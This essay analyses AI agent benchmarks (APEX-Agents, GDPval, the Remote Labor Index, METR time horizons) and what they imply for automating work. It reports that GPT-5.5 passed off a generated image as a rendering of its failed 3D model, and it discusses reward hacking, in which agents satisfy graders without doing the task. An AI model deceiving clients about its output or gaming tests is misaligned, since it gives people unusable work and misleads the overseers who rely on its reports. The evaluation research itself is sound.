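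*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test from the expert-recruitment company Mercor, requires the agent to find the information itself. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers role-played 33 client projects for five to ten days each, producing an average of 166 files per project, including emails, spreadsheets and presentations. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can solve only by using those files. One task is to work out a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another. Other experts who tried a sample of the tasks took about 1.4 hours per task on average. A language model grades each answer against a short list of criteria, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them.

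In January 2026 the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. By late September Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. The January and September scores come from slightly different tests. Mercor has revised the task set, and its leaderboard now runs models at their maximum reasoning effort, as *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out. The task writers could also test their drafts on the leading models of the time and make them harder, which probably lowered the first scores and makes the later progress look faster than it was.

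The same models can still do badly on a newer test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked eleven fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12%; it was Opus 5.5, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, where the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. The low scores should be discounted somewhat, because safety filters held Opus 5.5 back in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and the tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so benefit if models appear to need more training.

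### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Time a person needs | Who grades | What counts as success | First best score | Latest best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT FutureTech | Mostly 1–10 hours | Experienced workers | Usable without edits | About 60% on 1.5-hour tasks, mid-2024 | Over 70% on the same, third quarter of 2025 |
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Professionals, blind | At least as good as an expert's work | 47.6%, autumn 2025 | GDPval-AA only ranks models |
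| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | Trained evaluators | As good as the freelancer's work, and a client would accept it | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, mid-2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 1–2 hours | A language model | Meets every criterion on a list | 24.0%, January 2026 | 75.5%, September 2026, on revised tasks |

The obvious explanation is that some tests have longer tasks, but length explains surprisingly little. In the MIT data, the log-odds of an acceptable answer fall by only 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks that take an hour and a half. Going by the MIT slope, it would still succeed on about 54% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, the median for the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent in 2025 managed 2.5%. Within the index itself, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. (In coding,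 longer tasks clearly are harder for AI.)

The grading standard matters more. The MIT raters gave each answer a single score, and by those scores 60% of answers were usable but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Similarly, on APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but met all of them only 24.0% of the time.

Even so, the difference in standards can't explain the largest gap, which is between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The best score on GDPval was about twenty times the best score on the index. The index's evaluators check both that the work is as good as a professional's, which is GDPval's standard, and that a client would accept it. That makes the index somewhat stricter, but surely not by a factor of twenty. The models weren't very different either, since both tests included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

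The remaining explanation for the difference is the work itself. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own projects include far more design, 3D modelling and video, and often require the agent to deliver several files in specialised formats that fit together. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks.

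Opus 5.5's scores on legal work probably also differ partly because some tests supply more context than others. The MIT prompts contained everything the model needed. GDPval's requests were nearly as complete, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. In APEX-Agents and GDPx, finding the right file is part of the task. GDPx has many more files to search than APEX-Agents, and its makers tried to write tasks at the limit of what models can do.

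Automatic grading may add to the disagreement. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its pass rate for four older agents matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%. With newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. Grading a 3D project properly requires opening it in the right program and looking around, which agents do badly.

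APEX-Agents is easier to grade, because many of its criteria are single facts or figures. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of its judge's verdicts with experts' and found that 98.5% were correct. But those verdicts were on models from January 2026, and the other judge also looked accurate until it was used to grade newer models. The 75.5% might therefore be somewhat too high.

### How an agent loses a bathroom

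One project in the Remote Labor Index is a bathroom redesign. The client supplies a scan of the official floor plan, photos of the site and measurements. They want a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture options, and photorealistic pictures of the new bathroom. A designer would normally draw the plan from the measurements, build a 3D model from the plan, and make the pictures from the model, so that everything matches.

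GPT-5.5 failed at the 3D modeling stage, producing a misshapen model with no surface textures. It then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it as if it were a rendering of the model. A client who saw only the picture might have liked it, but a builder couldn't have worked from it because the room it showed had never been designed. Fable 5 drew a more accurate plan and built a more detailed model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

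When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations of the first agents, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The best agents now make mistakes that are harder to spot. For example, Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked good at first, but up close the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

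Such mistakes limit automation because a person has to find them. Spotting a faulty prong takes some knowledge of jewellery, though anyone can see that a video is far too short. GDPval's graders averaged more than an hour per comparison, on tasks that take about seven hours to do. Checking a single piece of work would be quicker, since the graders had to read at least two, but the check could still easily use up the tenth of the working time that the sample forecast at the start allowed for it.

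### Which work is nearest to automation, and what the tests leave out

The work closest to being automated is work where the agent gets a complete brief, can easily find the facts it needs, and produces text, code or a figure. The first agents to attempt the Remote Labor Index already did well at writing reports, collecting data from the web and programming interactive charts. They also succeeded at some creative work, such as making logos, advertisements and sound effects, and separating a singer's voice from the music. In the MIT study, the pass rate was 63.9% for office and administrative support and 55.6% for business and financial work. APEX-Agents suggests that agents given the files of a banking, consulting or legal project can now answer most of the specific questions they are asked about it. However, in 422 of its original 480 tasks, the agent only had to reply with a message. The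 best agents scored five to seven points lower when they had to create or edit a file.

Agents are furthest from being able to finish work that they can check only by looking at it closely or trying it out, such as architecture, video and games. How long this work takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. A professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game, but agents still can't do either, while they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

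Legal work doesn't fit in this order. It had the lowest pass rate of any job family in the MIT study, at 49.8%, and every model scored zero on legal tasks in GDPx. But on APEX-Agents, where a third of the original tasks were legal, the best agents now pass about three-quarters of all tasks. The tests therefore give conflicting evidence on Suleyman's forecast that AI will do "most" of a lawyer's tasks.

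All of these tests leave out work that depends on other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data or a company's own software. Mertens and colleagues had to leave out anything that takes several rounds of discussion. In real jobs, people also spend time working out what the task is, whereas in these tests someone has already done that.

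Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent with a perfect score on APEX-Agents, which tests those core activities, might therefore do less than half of what these people do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could automate digital professions from end to end.

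Employers can also test models on their own work instead of relying on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI did this with six models in November 2026. All six were newer than any model in the Remote Labor Index, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is a single employer with unusual work, so other firms might get different results.

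## How fast capability has grown

Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are little more than a year old, and their rising scores partly reflect changes to the tests. Measuring how fast AI improves requires a scale that can meaningfully score models released years apart. The best-known such scale is METR's time horizon, which rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to at least sixteen hours three years later. But it mostly covers software, and most of its tasks are now too easy for the best models.

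### How METR measures a time horizon

A METR team introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The team tested AI models on tasks mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks ranged from looking up a fact to debugging a complex system, and a program scored each one.

METR first hires specialists with about five years of experience on average and times them on the tasks. It typically records about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

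An agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

A more capable model has a higher *α*, while *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). For example, a model that completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours. On the same curve, it completes about 96% of five-minute tasks.

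The time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, though people often read it as how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people who were timed to new hires or freelancers, so an employee who knows the company's code might need much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of success on each one. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

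### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
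| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first four values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) released its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering recent values by up to 20%. The next three rows give the corrected values, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

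The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and only 89 days since 2024. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 89 days means about 17 times. Later estimates fall in between, at about four months, or eight times a year. Anthropic gave about four months in *When AI builds itself*, the AI Futures Project gave 4 to 4.5 months, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) gave 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These estimates all rest largely on METR's measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

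The choice of tasks also affects how fast measured capability grows. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the measured growth between them was faster. Results also vary on the same tasks. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks with different evaluation software, its horizon was 164 minutes instead of 122.

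### Where the measure runs out

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model fails and tasks it passes to place the model on this scale. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says the longest takes about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the interval around its estimate extends from five hours to more than sixty. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed how noisy the estimate is. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

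Critics also doubt METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a serious problem for interpreting a 12-hour horizon in an ordinary office, but it matters less for the growth rate. If the people in the sample took three times as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the trend, though, and METR relied mostly on estimates for the longest tasks.

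Cheating has become another source of uncertainty. An agent can sometimes satisfy a task's scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find such runs, and then has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks of about sixteen hours each. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails the other six. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if METR leaves those runs out. So the model's horizon could be shorter or longer than sixteen hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

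When METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave three values, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider them robust. For an automation forecast, it makes the most sense to count cheating as failure, because an employer gets no usable work from it. But this may understate what a model could do if its developer trained it not to cheat.

In November 2026, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The longer tasks should help METR tell the strongest models apart,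 but they make its results depend even more on estimates of how long people would take.

### Would the trend have predicted the next year?

One can test the trend by pretending to be in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had just come out with a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. A doubling time of 207 days, close to METR's original seven months, predicts

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours.

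A doubling time of 89 days predicts about 15 hours. The measured value for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of 97 days. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above what the slower trend predicted.

The faster trend appears to fit this growth better, but its 89-day doubling time wasn't available as a forecast in February 2025. METR calculated it in January 2026 from models that included most of the year's progress. METR also changed its tasks and corrected its curve-fitting between the two dates, so the start and end points weren't measured in exactly the same way. The next step after METR's calculation, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took only about two and a half months. Starting from 4.9 hours, the faster trend predicts about 9 hours and the slower one about 6, and both are within Opus 4.6's interval.

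In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 in a test in March. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative. People who extrapolated the seven-month trend have therefore underestimated progress since 2025, although it is hard to say by how much.

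### Other measures, and whether progress has accelerated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 37 benchmarks, still distinguishes between the newest models. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so the index shows no clear further acceleration in 2026.

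The ECI has no natural unit, but it can be roughly converted into time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR tested. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. If this relationship still holds, the horizon kept growing at about that pace after METR's tasks became too easy to measure it.

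Anthropic's own version of the index rose faster, and METR estimates that after October 2025 it rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Todd reports that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months, while outside estimates put the model on the ECI's existing trend. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large training run.

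Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more formal test in April. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of scores, added another observation and repeated the process.

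On the first three metrics, a single straight line predicted progress poorly. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Capability jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then grew two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it is now.

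WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on work under such limits. The series also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. The metrics that did accelerate mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Anyone who extends the faster trend to office work in general assumes it also holds for tasks that are harder to grade.

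### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth in technology often follows an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. METR rejects this shape for now because it has seen no sign that the horizon's growth is slowing. It also points out that with data from only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

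Growth on an S-curve can look exponential at first. In the simplest S-curve, the horizon *h* grows at the rate *rh*(1 − *h*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate. When the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than on an exponential. A doubling time of four months would have lengthened to about four and a half, far too small a change to detect in METR's data. About thirteen months later, the horizon would be at half the ceiling and the doubling time would be eight months.

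If the ceiling were 120 hours, or three working weeks, Opus 4.6 would have been at a tenth of it in February 2026. METR's nearly straight line up to that point therefore rules out a ceiling just above today's models, but not one at a few weeks or months of work. The ECI's steady rise until September is some evidence against a ceiling as low as three weeks, because growth should have slowed noticeably by then.

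Some people expect the curve to bend upwards instead. An AI that could do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. In a January research note, METR (2026) calls this a good argument, but says there is little data on how strongly the curve would bend, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to that. Todd mentions a more concrete reason, that a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to work for several months. A reader replied that junior programmers who can handle a feature lasting several weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. The reply is persuasive, since long projects need knowledge and judgement that short ones don't.

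Another objection is that METR's method itself produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, once METR assumes its success curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the trend. The choice of scale does matter, because on METR's curve a steady gain in success multiplies the horizon by a steady factor. But METR's calculation doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it doesn't guarantee that the next gain will arrive in four months rather than fourteen.

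Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Tasks barely get harder for AI as that time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early rise after GPT-4 may therefore have been easy progress. This can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because that growth started from a horizon of an hour, which was already past the easy range.

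Recent gains might also fade if they came only from letting models write longer chains of reasoning, since that gets expensive. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives some evidence that they didn't. It measured how long a task the model can do without writing out any reasoning, and put the 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier expected this kind of horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, so the estimate is rough, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is ahead of that forecast.

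An exponential is therefore a reasonable default for about a year ahead, but it is much less reliable for the end of 2029. With a doubling every four months, that date is about eleven doublings beyond Mythos Preview, compared with about eight doublings from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

### Outside software, and where grading is hard

METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore have a 12-hour horizon in software and a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of work.

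Growth rates vary too. *weirdml time horizons* estimated that time horizons on the WeirdML problems double every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.4 to 6.8 months. The horizons rely on language models' guesses of how long humans would take, calibrated against the author's own guesses for three tasks. This calibration made the horizons three to eight times shorter.

The time horizon is a poor measure for some office work. In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. By METR's method, the rise in the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks from about 60% to 70% would therefore mean that their horizon grew about fortyfold in little more than a year. Employers, however, would have noticed only that one more answer in ten was acceptable. Outside software, tracking the success rate on a fixed set of tasks is often more informative than converting it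 into hours.

OpenAI has estimated how often agents succeed at its own researchers' work, which is messier than METR's benchmark tasks. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Extending the pattern gives a doubling time of roughly three to five months, about as fast as on METR's benchmark. Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the task length agents could manage at 80% success grew much more slowly.

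However, the level of capability is far lower than on the benchmark. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, months after Mythos Preview had reached a 50% horizon of at least sixteen hours on METR's tasks. Results also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

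Open-ended work can be hard for agents even when the result is easy to measure. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public challenge in which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4% at that rate. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

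There is even less evidence of growth on work that calls for judgement. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation designs did improve somewhat, with METR rating those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

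## From working half the time to working reliably

METR usually gives time horizons for a 50% success rate because that rate is the easiest to estimate, but few employers could rely on an agent that fails half the time. Suppose an agent takes over from a clerk who does ten separate tasks a day. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task, it will have a day without failures about once in a thousand days. At 80% it will have one about every nine days, at 95% about three days in five, and at 99% about nine days in ten. To replace the clerk, the agent needs a success rate near the top of that range, or someone has to catch its mistakes at low cost.

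### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the simplest possible assumption about how agents fail, which is that failure is equally likely in every minute of a task. As in METR's measurements, the minutes are those a skilled person would need. An agent's success rate then decays with task length the way a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the 50% time horizon *T*₅₀ is the half-life. On a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

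*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of finishing it. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that counts as able to do one day's work doesn't automatically count as able to do two.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

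The 80% horizon is about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 0.15, and the 99% horizon about 0.014. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, agents can do tasks of a given length with 80% reliability about a year after they can do them with 50% reliability, and with 99% reliability about four years after. If horizons double every four months, the delays are roughly six months and two years.

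The formula fits work in which many steps must all succeed and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake. People seem to do better than it predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people notice and repair their mistakes, though Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

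### Measured reliability is worse than the formula predicts

When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to the 19 minutes his formula predicts. The formula fits later models less well. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, where the formula predicts 93 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, from which the formula predicts at least 5 hours at 80%. The measured figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain News.

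METR reads both numbers off its success curve, on which

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*),

where *b* is the steepness of the curve. Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.84, if its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours. That is enough to calculate what the curve predicts for stricter standards.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
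| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |

So a model that could complete software tasks that take two days half the time could probably complete only tasks of about half an hour 95% of the time, which is the standard in the sample forecast at the start. If its 50% horizon was longer than 16 hours, the last two times in the right-hand column would be even shorter.

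The figures for 99% reliability are little more than guesses. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### Why the 80% horizons are so short

Some of the shortfall comes from the way METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting these failures makes the whole curve slope more gently, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In March, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. But the agents did fail those easy tasks, and an employer would probably mind that more than failures on hard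 ones.

Errors in the human times also push the 80% horizon down. METR's rough guess is that correcting them would raise it by 20%, but the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 also dates from before METR fixed its curve-fitting mistake, which had generally lowered 80% horizons. And it falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer. A small error in the success rate can therefore move the 80% horizon by many minutes.

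The rest of the shortfall may arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes, which is a sixth of the 50% horizon instead of a third. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

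Alternatively, the failure rate may really fall as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

*p* = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*).

The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1, falls during the task if *κ* is below 1, and rises if *κ* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. The measured ratios were 9% for Opus 4.5 and at most 19% for Mythos Preview, so a *κ* of 0.6 comes closer to them than a constant failure rate does. Larger models failed less often overall, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value.

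These results persuaded Ord that his original formula was too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The lower reliability on shorter tasks is bad news for automation, because an employer who wants high reliability has to give the agent short tasks. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. Ord therefore calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

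Ord may have given up his first view too easily. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a curve like METR's or Hamilton's can't show that failure rates fall as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If every task has its own constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task, so requiring two successes should halve the horizon. In METR's current data, requiring two successes shortened the leading models' horizons by a factor of only about 1.4. Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on, and some evidence that they rise for the leading models.

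That evidence depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In METR's current data, the evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on, though in the older data it remains for three of the five leading models. Zhao also discloses that AI systems did much of the preprint's mathematics and drafting. But the proof about mixtures relies on well-known statistics, and it is enough to undermine the claim that agents become safer the longer they work.

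### Consistency, and knowing when the work is wrong

An employer can handle failures more easily if they always occur on the same tasks, because a person can do those tasks and leave the rest to the agent. METR's data are fairly encouraging here. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of a model on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. But this also means that rerunning the agent after a failure usually won't help.

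In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested reliability more directly. The Princeton team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning through several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that an earlier review had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

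Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

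The low consistency scores make the agents look less consistent than they are. Each task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that solves a task in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, the same as one that solves it once in five. The overall reliability score also weights consistency, robustness and self-assessment equally, which is a matter of judgement. Still, the near-flat result on GAIA is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability improves automatically as models become more capable.

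Agents' confidence in their own work has become more accurate on average. When recent models, especially Claude models, say they are 80% sure, they come closer to being right 80% of the time than older models did. But an employer also needs to know which pieces of work are wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help a reviewer find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, a person would therefore still have to check all of an agent's work, not just the parts the agent was unsure about.

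### When unreliable work still pays

Unreliable agents can save money long before they can work alone. Suppose a person can do a task for *h*, an agent's attempt costs *c*, and checking the attempt costs *v*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average cost is *c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* whenever

*c* + *v* < *ph*.

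In words, the agent's cost plus the cost of checking must be less than the success rate times the human cost.

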